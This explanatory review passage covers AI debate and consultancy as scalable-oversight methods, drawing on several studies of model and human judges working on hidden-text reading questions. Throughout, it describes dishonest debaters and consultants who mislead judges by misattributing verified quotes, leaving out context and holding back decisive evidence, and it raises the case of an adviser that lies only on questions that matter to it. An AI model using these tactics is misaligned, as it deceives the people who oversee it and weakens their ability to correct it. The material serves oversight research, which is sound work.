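Model judges also preferred longer arguments, which won more often in a tournament on 291 questions where debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words. One method of improving arguments had already made them both more successful and longer, so nobody could tell whether they were better. The researchers then set a target of 100 words and discarded drafts with fewer than 70 or more than 150. To have enough drafts left, they generated three for each one they needed. Consultants had twice these limits, so a transcript could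 contain at most 900 words in either format.

Making debate and consultancy equal in total length doesn't completely remove the bias towards longer speeches. A consultant's speech is still twice as long as a debater's, and a judge that favours length may trust the consultant too much, whether the consultant is right or wrong. That would pull accuracy in consultancy towards 50%. This might explain part of GPT-4-Turbo's poor result in consultancy, but it could explain the result for human judges only if they also favour longer speeches.

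Overconfidence was the only bias the researchers measured but did not correct. In every condition, GPT-4-Turbo gave its chosen answers higher probabilities than its accuracy justified. This does not affect the accuracy figures, which depend only on the answer chosen, but it makes the model's confidence an unreliable way to filter its verdicts. This is especially true in consultancy, where accuracy stayed fairly low even among the most confident verdicts. Model judges also treated quotes that the program had failed to verify as genuine, until the researchers rewrote the judges' prompt.

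A model judge could have achieved more than 76% accuracy on these debates. Showing GPT-4-Turbo four debates with the correct answers before it judged a new one raised its accuracy by about 6 points. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates at New York University. It became about as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger model from Anthropic, when they trained it to give only the correct answer, but it did worse when they also trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

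### Replication with Gemini on three kinds of text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison at Google DeepMind with different models and more varied questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small model that anyone can download. In three of their nine tasks, the judge could not see the text, and they sampled 128 questions from each.

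One task used QuALITY questions from the 400 that Khan and colleagues had selected. Another used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, a set of very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the hidden text.

The three stronger judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with either consultancy or the no-text baseline. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was no more accurate with debate than with no text. Every judge did best when it read the article itself, so Gemma 7B could get useful information from an article but not from two much stronger models arguing about it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is an unfamiliar task for language models because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

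*When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that newer models also need a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate as judges. In its experiments on code and logic problems, judges such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash oversaw stronger models. Some of the judges that failed to benefit summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. Those tasks had no hidden text, so the threshold may be different for stories.

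QuALITY is the cleanest test of the three hidden-text tasks. Models probably know many of the facts behind the BoolQ questions already, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, so a judge may not need the article. In the GPQA task, the dishonest debater has to find supporting quotes in a text written to explain why the other answer is right, which is much harder than defending a wrong answer about a long story. The significance tests combined all three tasks, so they don't establish how strong the effect is on each. For QuALITY, the replication uses the same questions with different models.

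The study was also less strict about length. Kenton and colleagues asked both debaters and consultants for at most 150 words per turn, so two debaters could present twice as much evidence as one consultant. This could have favoured debate, but cutting both formats from three turns to one made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that the amount of text was not decisive.

The two studies had different findings about some of the methods. Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments did not make Gemini's debates significantly more useful to the judge than taking the first one. They had the debater model itself choose the most persuasive argument, whereas Khan and colleagues used a copy of the judge. Judging each question with the answers in both orders did not change the average accuracy either. Using both orders mattered more in Khan and colleagues'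 study, where the correct answer always came first in the unswapped transcripts. Kenton and colleagues placed the correct answer at random and concluded that this was enough.

### Whether the judges already knew the stories

A model judge may have seen both the stories and QuALITY's questions and answers in training, since all of them are online. GPT-4-Turbo answered 48% of the questions correctly without the text, which is no better than guessing. It would have scored far higher if it had memorised most of the answers. But with 47 questions the standard error is about 7 points, so it could still have known a few of them.

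This baseline cannot exclude the possibility that several exact quotes from a story make a model recall it even if a short question does not. Consultancy provides some evidence against this. A consultant also quotes the story, and GPT-4-Turbo was right only 54% of the time after reading those quotes. If the quotes had made the model recall the plot, it should have noticed when the consultant was lying. This result applies only to GPT-4-Turbo, so researchers using a newer model as the judge would have to repeat the check.

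People scored 60% without the text, 12 points more than GPT-4-Turbo. Few of them can have read these stories, so memory is unlikely to explain their higher score. The two baselines used different questions, and the human baseline had only 24, with about 20 judgements each. People guessing at the same question tend to make the same guess, so the extra judgements add little information. If people could infer the answer from the wording of just five questions, and guessed at random between two answers on the other 19, they would score (5 + 9.5) / 24, or 60%, on average.

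The choice of questions also affects the baseline. Khan and colleagues used a strict filter and tempting wrong answers, which make a guess from general knowledge less likely to succeed and could even push accuracy below 50%. The baseline should be higher in a study that pairs the correct answer with a random wrong one, because some random answers are easy to dismiss. The number of points that debate adds to the baseline is therefore comparable between studies only if they use similar questions and wrong answers.

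## What quotes contribute and what verification can check

Verified quotes are almost the only thing a judge in these experiments can be sure of. If judges rely mostly on the quotes, the arguments around them might matter little, or even do harm.

### How the checking program works

Khan and colleagues prompted each debater to put every quote between a pair of tags. A program removes the punctuation from the tagged text and the story, converts both to lowercase, and searches the story for the quote as one unbroken string. It labels the quote "verified" if it finds the string and "unverified" if it doesn't. It ignores everything outside the tags, so words in ordinary quotation marks get no label. Human judges see verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

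The model judge's prompt explains the labels and tells it to trust only verified quotes. Debaters see the labels on their earlier speeches, and their prompt warns that unverified quotes will count against them. The program also checks the quotes in all 16 drafts of a speech before the stand-in judge compares them, so a draft with invented quotes is less likely to be chosen.

This test checks only the wording of a quote. One wrong word makes a quote fail, but a debater can still quote a fragment that reverses the meaning of its sentence. For example, if a story contains the line "Nobody believed that the captain was a thief", the program would verify the quote "the captain was a thief". Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a character's question as a statement.

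The interface that Michael and colleagues built for human debaters also lists all the quotes in a side panel, in story order, so the judge can tell which quoted events come first. In the debate about *The Cool War*, the order of events helped the judge decide. The judge also asked twice for the full passage around the remark about the United States. When the dishonest debater finally quoted more of it, the new lines showed Pashkov pocketing the Cubans' invoice, which supported the honest debater's account.

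Labels help only if the judge uses them, and at first the model judge did not. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and either removed the labels from one debater's quotes or changed "verified" to "unverified", without changing the wording. With their first prompt, the judge was about equally accurate whichever debater's labels they changed. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the labels more explicitly and to have the judge consider, before answering, whether verified quotes supported each side. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were labeled "unverified" and low when the correct side's were.

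Since the words were the same, the judge was reacting to the label. That reaction discourages debaters from inventing quotes, but it also means an honest debater could lose by miscopying a sentence. This seems rare. When the researchers reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong, they attributed none of the errors to unverified quotes from the honest side.

### Genuine quotes and false claims

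A verified quote may still not support the debater's claim, as the debate about the travelling family shows. Reba's words about building a community are genuine, but they don't mention religion, and settlers of any kind might want a community. Grampa's complaint about the "'23 models" is also genuine, but it doesn't mention regret over a purchase. A careful judge can notice these gaps from the quotes alone.

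A problem with a quote is harder to notice when the missing information is elsewhere in the story. Khan and colleagues print a debate about a girl named Teena, who hikes with her neighbour Eddie. The correct answer is that they look for radioactive rocks, find none and have lunch, and the wrong answer is that Eddie teaches Teena about isotopes on the hike. The dishonest debater quoted Eddie's real explanation of isotopes, but Eddie gives it later, over dinner. The honest debater pointed this out and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

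In another debate the honest side failed to correct a similar error. The question was what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator turn out to be visitors from other planets, and each explains why he has come to Earth. Paul is researching human flesh for a meat company, and the narrator is looking for wars that tourists could watch. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's words and attributed them to Paul. The honest debater objected in both later rounds but kept repeating Paul's own line, which doesn't show who is speaking either.

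The judge complained about this and then chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. One reason the judge gave was that the dishonest debater's statement was highlighted as a quote. The highlighting proved only that somebody in the story says those words, but the judge treated it as a reason to believe that Paul says them. The honest debater could have shown whether he does by quoting 16 consecutive words of the story, from the narrator's question to the start of Paul's answer. A program could also have shown this by displaying the sentences before and after each quote.

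Debaters can also mislead a judge by leaving things out, even if every quote they give is accurate. In one consultancy, the question was why nobody in a small town has heard of Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted a post-office worker and the police, none of whom knew him. The judge asked whether Gorka could be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that the townspeople didn't seem to know of any such visitor, and never mentioned a line in the story about centuries of travel between the stars. The judge chose the false name with 55% confidence.

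The program also cannot check a claim that something is not in the story. In another session, a consultant with the correct answer had to persuade the judge that an agency did not use brain implants to prevent crime. GPT-4-Turbo, which was asking the questions, demanded proof twice, and the consultant could only list the methods that the story does mention. A dishonest consultant can give the same kind of reply. Participants in the study by Michael and colleagues noted that a consultant who is asked for evidence against its answer can claim there is none.

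The lack of a quote is more informative when the claim is about a specific event. In the study by Khan and colleagues, one consultant argued that a senator had reprimanded a man called Conners. When the judge pressed twice for evidence, the consultant kept quoting a passage about somebody getting a senator's secretary drunk, then admitted that the story does not describe a reprimand. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

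### Quotes alone and arguments alone

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in three versions to measure what quotes and arguments each contribute. In the first, GPT-4-Turbo could use both quotes and arguments, as in the main experiments. In the second it could use only arguments, and in the third only quotes. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge. In both debate and consultancy, removing the quotes made the judge less accurate, and removing the arguments made it much more accurate.

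Verified text helped the judge, as expected, but the judge surprisingly did worse when debaters could also explain what the text meant. If these explanations had helped both sides equally, accuracy should have stayed about the same, so they must have helped the wrong side more. Khan and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments are more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

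The debate about Teena suggests a reason. The quotes about isotopes support the wrong answer only if the judge believes that Eddie was speaking on the hike, and the dishonest debater had to make that claim in its own words. The honest debater could quote Eddie's plan to look for uranium and his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches, and these quotes need much less explanation. Question writers base the correct answer on the story, so the story usually contains direct evidence for it. The evidence for a wrong answer is more likely to depend on a misleading interpretation.

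A debate with only quotes still has two opposing sides, as did the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which two programs revealed pixels to a judge without arguing about them. The result is therefore no evidence against having an opponent. It does raise a problem for rebuttal, which consists mostly of argument, because the arguments did more harm than good overall for this judge. But the test removed the opening speeches and rebuttals together, so the rebuttals may still have helped if the opening speeches did more harm than the rebuttals did good.

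Part of the benefit of using only quotes may come from showing the judge more of the story, since a debater who doesn't have to write arguments has more room to quote. Stronger debaters in the same study also used more verified quotes. This is consistent with quotes helping the judge, but it could equally mean that better models are better at copying text.

People might also be harder to mislead than GPT-4-Turbo was. The closest comparison with human judges is the single-turn study of 2022. Accuracy also fell there when arguments were added to quotes, but the drop was too small to be a clear effect, and the judges could open the story. Still, neither experiment gives evidence that adding arguments to well-chosen quotes helps judges.

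### What human judges relied on and where they went wrong

In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 human judges (81%) also said that quotes mattered most to them. The survey was small, and the judges answered it several weeks before the main test began. People don't always know what persuaded them, so this is weak evidence on its own.

The judges' mistakes are more informative. In the main test, judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. For each mistake, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story, and noted what had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues had done the same for sessions with human debaters. The table compares the causes that both groups recorded, as shares of the sessions that judges got wrong. A mistake can have several causes.

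| Cause of the error | Debate, people arguing | Debate, GPT-4-Turbo arguing | Consultancy, people arguing | Consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo arguing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side used evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| Judge overlooked evidence or a clear argument | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Correct side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 26% | – | – |
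| Correct answer was only implied in the story | 4% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

Missing or badly chosen evidence is the most common cause in every column. In debates between models, the story often contained a quote that would have proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent, but the honest debater didn't use it and sometimes repeated an old quote instead. In consultancies, only the consultant could supply the decisive quote, and the consultant had a reason to hide it.

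Judges erred in 12% of debates, and poor use of evidence by the correct side contributed to 67% of those errors, or about 8% of all debates. They erred in 22% of consultancies, and evidence that the judge could not extract from the consultant contributed to 74% of those errors, or about 16% of all consultancies. The second problem can arise only when the consultant defends the wrong answer, which happens about half the time, so it contributed to a wrong verdict in roughly a third of the sessions with a dishonest consultant.

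These figures don't show how many mistakes better quotes would have prevented. The researchers knew the correct answer and could read the story, which made it easy to find a better quote for almost any lost debate. They also reviewed only the wrong judgements, and honest debaters may often have chosen poor quotes in debates they won.

Some answers are also difficult to prove by quoting. Khan and colleagues recorded this problem in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, but in only 5% of the consultancies. Beth Barnes raised a similar concern about implied meanings in 2022. A reader may know that a character is jealous from a dozen small remarks, none of which proves it alone. For such a question, the debater must explain how the remarks fit together, so removing all the arguments would probably do more harm than it did in the quotes-only test. Khan and colleagues chose questions on which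 every careful reader agreed, which should favour quotes.

### Why the amount of quoted text does not explain the gain

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the format that revealed more of the story did not produce better verdicts, which suggests that judges did not benefit from debate simply because they saw more text. The table shows how much text the debaters or consultants quoted, excluding repeated quotes. The shares of the story for GPT-4 are estimates based on the average number of rounds and the average story length.

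| Condition | New quoted characters per round | Share of the story revealed | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 3.5% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 5.8% | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | about 1.7% | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | about 2.6% | 80% |

Human consultants quoted more per round than both human debaters combined, and their sessions lasted longer. Judges in human consultancies therefore saw about 1,600 characters of the story, compared with about 970 in human debates, but they answered correctly less often.

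The rest of the transcript was the speakers' own words. Two human debaters together wrote about 960 characters of argument per round, and a consultant wrote about 600. Because consultancies lasted longer, the totals were similar, at roughly 2,600 characters in a debate and 2,400 in a consultancy. Judges reached better verdicts in debates, which had about 40% less quoted text and slightly more argument than consultancies. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that argument mostly helps the wrong side, although the debaters and judges in this comparison were all human.

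Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's claims, so the consultant has to quote a lot of text to support them. In a debate, a claim that the opponent fails to refute becomes more believable even without a quote. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

The amount of text revealed also depends partly on how a session goes, since a judge who remains unsure will ask for more. A consultancy could therefore reveal a lot of text because the judge was struggling. The comparison shows that debate did not win by supplying more quotes, but extra quotes could still be useful.

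The GPT-4 results are consistent with this. GPT-4 revealed far less of the story than human consultants did, and 26% of its quoted text in consultancy and 35% in debate was repeated. Judges were still slightly more accurate with GPT-4 than with human consultants, but the model's clumsy lying helped them, so this result is weak evidence about how much text a judge needs.

### How much of a source a judge needs

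Later research on model judges gives a better idea of how much text is enough. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well language models found errors in a text, either with or without the source it should have agreed with. Each model judged alone, with no debate.

Seeing the source affected scores more than the choice of judge did. On the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, where chance is 0.5, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. A more capable judge still can't find a contradiction with a passage it hasn't seen, just as a capable judge in a consultancy can't find a quote that the consultant withholds.

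The judges found 98% as many errors with only the most relevant 11% of the source as they did with all of it. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors they found by 2 to 5 percentage points. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Text that looks relevant but isn't can therefore mislead judges, as the quotes in the Teena and Tangier debates could.

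These results suggest that a judge can do well with a small part of a story if it is the right part. Kumar and colleagues selected the sentences closest to the claims the judge had to check. In a debate, two competing debaters select the text, while in a consultancy a single consultant does. That could explain why judges learned more from 3.5% of a story in debate than from 5.8% in consultancy. The comparison with Kumar and colleagues is loose, because spotting an error in a summary or a short answer is a different task from working out what happened in a story.

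A simple change to the judge's instructions also reduced false alarms by about 14%. The source's sentences were numbered, and the judge had to cite one for every complaint. Debate researchers could similarly require the judge to name the quote that supports each step of its reasoning. In the Tangier debate, this might have made it obvious that no quote identified the speaker.

### Debates without a text to quote

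Khan and colleagues state that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is correct. An opponent could object, but the judge would have no text to check the two conflicting accounts against. The lower accuracy with arguments alone supports this concern.

They reply that useful debates will probably rely on evidence that somebody can check. Debaters could quote trusted sources or data, and those arguing about mathematics or physics might use simulators or experimental results. Michael and colleagues make similar suggestions, including running code in debates about computer programs and linking to web pages for open-ended questions.

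This is a reasonable answer, but evidence will usually be harder to check than it was for a short story. The story is complete, and whatever it establishes is true for the purposes of the question. A verified quote from a scientific paper shows only that the paper contains those words, and the paper may be wrong. Selection is also a bigger problem with thousands of papers, because a debater can find real quotes to support many false claims. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with a much larger body of evidence.

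Some knowledge may have no quotable source. A language model can know something from its training without being able to identify where it learned it. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, which may depend on thousands of cases that no short list of quotes could represent. An honest debater with that kind of knowledge might be right but have no quote to show the judge.

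## What the opponent adds: two sides, comparison and rebuttal

Adding an opponent to a consultancy lets the judge hear a case for both answers, compare the two cases, and see each debater respond to the other. Most studies compare only full consultancy with full debate, so their results don't show which of these changes helps. Arnesen and colleagues also tested two formats between consultancy and debate.

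### Four formats with the same judge

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. It judged 433 HARD questions from QuALITY in four formats.

In single consultancy, one consultant gives two speeches for one answer, and the judge says how likely that answer is to be correct. The consultant argues for each answer in a separate session, and both sessions count towards accuracy. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's probabilities from these two sessions into one verdict per question. In double consultancy, the judge reads the speeches for both answers in one transcript, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. In debate, each debater reads the other's opening speech before writing a second speech.

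| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% | 4 points |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% | 3 points |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, with replies | 77% | 2 points |

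Debate beats single consultancy by nine points. Four come from scoring both sides, three from the judge seeing them together, and two from the other differences between debate and double consultancy.

The four points from ensembling are the most surprising, because the judge reads nothing new. Suppose the correct answer to the question about the travelling family is money. After hearing a consultant argue for money, the judge puts 80% on it. After hearing the other consultant, the judge puts 60% on missionaries, which leaves 40% for money. In single consultancy, these are one correct verdict and one wrong one. Ensembled consultancy averages the two probabilities for money, (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%, and the question counts as correct because the judge believed the right consultant more strongly.

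Averaging can only help on questions where one of the two verdicts is right and the other wrong. If these made up 40% of all questions, for example, averaging would have to get 60% of them right to raise accuracy by four points.

Double consultancy lets the judge compare the two cases directly, whereas a judge who reads them in separate sessions has to imagine the alternative when rating each one.

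So about seven of the nine points require no exchange between the debaters, though the exact split is uncertain. Arnesen and colleagues also report accuracy separately for easy and hard questions. They call a question easy if an early version of their debater, which could read the story, would have chosen to defend the correct answer. By this definition, 66% of the questions were easy.

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
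|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Combining the two groups gives steps of about 4.6, 2.9 and 1.5 points, so the last step probably adds less than two points. Almost all of that gain comes from the hard questions. On easy questions, debate beats double consultancy by only 0.3 points, perhaps because the case for the wrong answer already looks weak beside the case for the right one. On hard questions the difference is 3.7 points, more than either of the other steps adds. An opponent may matter most when even a model that has read the story might choose the wrong answer. But there are only about 150 hard questions, so some of this difference could be chance.

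### Why the last step does not measure rebuttal

Rebuttal may not explain the last step. Only debaters can reply to each other, but they were also trained differently from the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded the consultants for convincing the judge on their own, and the debaters for convincing the judge against an opponent. The debaters may therefore have learned to write better speeches in general, including opening speeches that reply to nobody.

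In a further experiment that supports this, Arnesen and colleagues trained new models to give only one speech each. Neither model can then reply to the other, so a debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From halfway through, the judge was more accurate with every saved version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants. The difference was statistically significant except against the final consultants.

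Training against an opponent therefore improved the speeches even when no rebuttal was possible, and this could explain all of the last step. The judge was also as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn debates, which suggests that the rebuttals in the second speeches didn't help much.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The debaters may not have rebutted each other properly, or the judge may not have used their rebuttals. The debate about the travelling family fits the first explanation, because in their second speeches each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a quote and claims that the story doesn't support the other's answer. A judge who can't read the story learns little from two nearly identical accusations. The debaters were also copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, and a stronger one might have found better objections.

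The second explanation also has support, although it comes from a task with no hidden text. Kenton and colleagues reviewed 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. The judge's logical errors caused 11 of the 12 mistakes. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this.

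### Longer debates and questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues tested whether more rounds of rebuttal make judges more accurate, using debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. The researchers suspect that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate continues.

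In consultancy, by contrast, more rounds made the judge more accurate, mainly because consultants with the wrong answer became less convincing. This may be an effect of questioning, since a model questions the consultant between rounds. A judge who asks for missing evidence does part of an opponent's work, but doesn't know what to ask for without seeing the text. Nobody questioned the consultants in the four-way comparison, so its 68% accuracy may underestimate how accurate a judge can be with one adviser.

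Letting the judge ask questions did not help in debate, where an opponent is already looking for weaknesses. It made no difference to human judges, and it lowered the accuracy of every model judge that Khan and colleagues tested on the 400 reading comprehension questions.

Kenton and colleagues, who found no significant difference between one turn and three, also varied the order of speaking. In most of their debates the two sides wrote simultaneously, but in others one debater spoke second in every round, so the other side could not answer the final rebuttal. Accuracy did not change significantly, though it should have fallen if final rebuttals strongly influenced the judge, because the wrong side would have won some debates merely by speaking last.

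These results may reflect the questions as much as the value of rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues point out that if extra rounds don't help on QuALITY, judges can probably answer its questions from the opening speeches, leaving little for a rebuttal to add. They thought trained models might make better use of later rounds, but the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained for two turns did not. In 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found a similar pattern on code and logic problems, where a single critique was enough.

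Rebuttal could help more when the answer depends on one well-hidden flaw. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies how a person can check a single AI system's claim without an opponent. In one example, the system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the person checks requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of 50 requirements, each check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem, and a person who makes 20 checks will miss it about two times in three. An opponent who knew the schedule could point to the conflict immediately, and the judge would need only one check. In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected rebuttal to work this way. In a debate about a story, by contrast, each side can usually put its best quote in the opening speech, so rebuttal may add less.

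People may also use rebuttals better than models do. The judge in the debate about *The Cool War* changed sides after a rebuttal, and some of the other judges in that study chose the wrong answer because they stopped before hearing one. The two-turn study of 2022 is evidence against this, although its judges could open the story. None of the hidden-text experiments gave human judges a double consultancy, so it is still unknown how much rebuttal helps people.

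### How much consultancy handicaps the judge

If hearing only one side accounts for much of the gap, debate's advantage depends on how badly judges cope with a lone adviser. The consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who tends to agree will make many mistakes. The limit is easy to work out. If a judge agrees with the consultant in a share *a* of the sessions, and *a* is at least 50%, then

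highest possible accuracy = 150% − a

If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time, by accepting every correct answer and rejecting one wrong answer in five. A judge who accepts 72% can be right at most 78% of the time.

Before Arnesen and colleagues trained it, their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultants had not yet been trained to persuade. They also report that the judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers who introduced consultancy called that judge far too exploitable. A judge's tendency to agree does less damage in debate, because the judge can't agree with both sides.

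This helps explain why GPT-4-Turbo scored only 54% with consultancy in the main test by Khan and colleagues, 22 points lower than with debate. When they compared several judge models, the stronger ones answered more questions correctly after reading the story or a debate, but were hardly better at judging consultancies. With stronger judges, consultancy therefore closed a smaller share of the accuracy gap between having no text and having the full text.

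Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge partly to remove this bias. By the end of the consultants' training, the judge agreed with them about half the time, as it should. Debate still beat single consultancy, but by 9 points rather than 22. The two studies also used different debaters, so the bias may not explain the whole difference.

Human judges seem to be less biased than the untrained model. Based on the verdicts in the study by Michael and colleagues, people agreed with human consultants about 64% of the time and with GPT-4, which was bad at lying, only about 44% of the time. Debate's 10-point advantage with human judges is much closer to the result with the trained judge than to the 22 points, so the larger figure is a poor guide to what an opponent adds for a careful judge.

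Even for an unbiased judge, an adviser who is wrong half the time is unusual. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person reviewing one AI system's answer is in a similar position to the judge in a consultancy, but people would soon stop using an assistant that was wrong that often. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

The usual defence is that consultancy models a worst case of training on human approval, in which nothing favours right answers over convincing wrong ones. Consultancy does not predict how often real systems will be wrong.

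A second defence of the baseline is that starting both formats at 50% makes it easier to see how much useful information each one gives the judge. One of the researchers behind the baseline argued this in a comment on an online post about consultancy. If an adviser were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by agreeing with everything it said, without supervising it at all. The researcher added that nobody should use an adviser with randomly assigned answers to settle real questions.

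These are good reasons to use consultancy to study how debate works, but they don't show that debate is better than the simplest practical alternative, which is to ask one system for its answer and its reasons.

### Letting the adviser choose its answer

The post *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed a stronger baseline. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. During training, the judge reads the adviser's argument and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and this probability is the adviser's reward. After training, the adviser's choice is the final answer, and the judge gives no verdict.

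Letting the adviser choose which answer to defend can work even if the adviser would like to deceive, provided that true answers are easier to defend. Suppose again that the judge would assign the correct answer a probability of 80% after hearing the case for it, and the wrong answer 60% after hearing the case for that. In ordinary consultancy, the judge accepts whichever answer is argued and is right half the time. An adviser that maximizes its reward will choose the correct answer every time. It makes the same comparison between the two cases as ensembled consultancy, but before arguing. If the wrong answer is easier to defend, the same incentive leads the adviser to choose it.

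Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate as well. Suppose correct answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument varies widely and unpredictably. The verdict in a single debate would then be close to random. But over thousands of rewards, an adviser would learn that correct answers do slightly better, and would choose them consistently. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with suitable training, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

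The example assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing one. Another commenter objected that much of debate's effect comes from comparing the arguments. A judge might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, and on another occasion accept a proof that it is irrational, but a judge who sees both has to choose between them. The three-point gain from ensembled to double consultancy supports this objection, because the speeches came from the same consultants and only the comparison was new. Roger agreed that interactions between arguments would often matter with very capable systems, but replied that only experiments could show when and for which tasks.

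Kenton and colleagues ran a partial test using their existing consultancy and debate sessions. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5, the consultant model, which answer it would choose after reading the text, and kept the consultancies in which it happened to be defending that answer. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending the model's preferred answer as the protagonist. On the three tasks with hidden text, the model chose the correct answer 88% of the time.

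Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on these tasks. The reason is partly arithmetic, because with an adviser this reliable

judge accuracy = 0.88 × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + 0.12 × (accuracy when it is wrong)

A judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 88%. A judge who catches half of the adviser's errors gains 6 points, but must also accept 93% of its correct answers to score 88% overall. An opponent makes this harder because it argues against the adviser's correct answers as well as its mistakes, and judges in open debate did reject more of the correct answers.

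In return, judges caught many more of the errors in open debate than in open consultancy. In consultancy, the adviser convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong, while in debate they followed the protagonist less often when it was wrong.

Both results matter because a judge can serve two purposes. Someone who wants correct answers from a system that is usually right and has no reason to deceive them would do better with open consultancy. Debate should have to beat open consultancy before anyone recommends it for this use, and here it did not.

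A judge whose verdicts train the system has a different job, which is to catch the adviser's mistakes. The adviser gets about 120 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those are the ones where it could learn from a correction. If the judge approves wrong answers as readily as right ones, training rewards the mistakes too. High accuracy can hide this problem because it comes mostly from the roughly 880 questions the adviser answered correctly. High accuracy also doesn't protect against an adviser that is honest on most questions but lies on the few that matter to it.

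Judges were also worse at catching wrong answers that the model had chosen itself than wrong answers that the experimenters had assigned, as in ordinary consultancy. With correct answers, they did about equally well in both cases. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. Many of the assigned wrong answers are also ones the model would never have chosen, and the text may offer little support for them. Ordinary consultancy may therefore overstate how often an adviser is wrong and how easily a judge can tell.

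The experiment does not settle whether the training that Roger proposed would work, because the model chose the answer it considered correct and was not rewarded for choosing the more convincing one. A full test would require training an adviser to convince the judge and then checking whether it still chose the correct answer. It would also need a fairer version of debate, since one debater had to oppose the protagonist even when the protagonist was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, even if they defend the same answer, as Irving and colleagues allowed in the original game.

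## Whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate

Rewarding debaters for winning makes them more persuasive but may not make them more truthful, so it makes sense only if judges stay accurate as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this by building 20 debaters of different strengths, without training any models to win. They measured how persuasive each debater was and how often a judge found the correct answer when two copies of it argued. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

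### Win rates and Elo ratings

A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer that debater defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the researchers ran every match twice, with the debaters swapping answers for the second run, and averaged the results. If debater A beats debater B 80% of the time with one set of answers and 40% with the other, A's win rate is 60%, and A is the more persuasive of the two. This calculation doesn't need an answer key, so it would also work on questions that nobody can answer yet.

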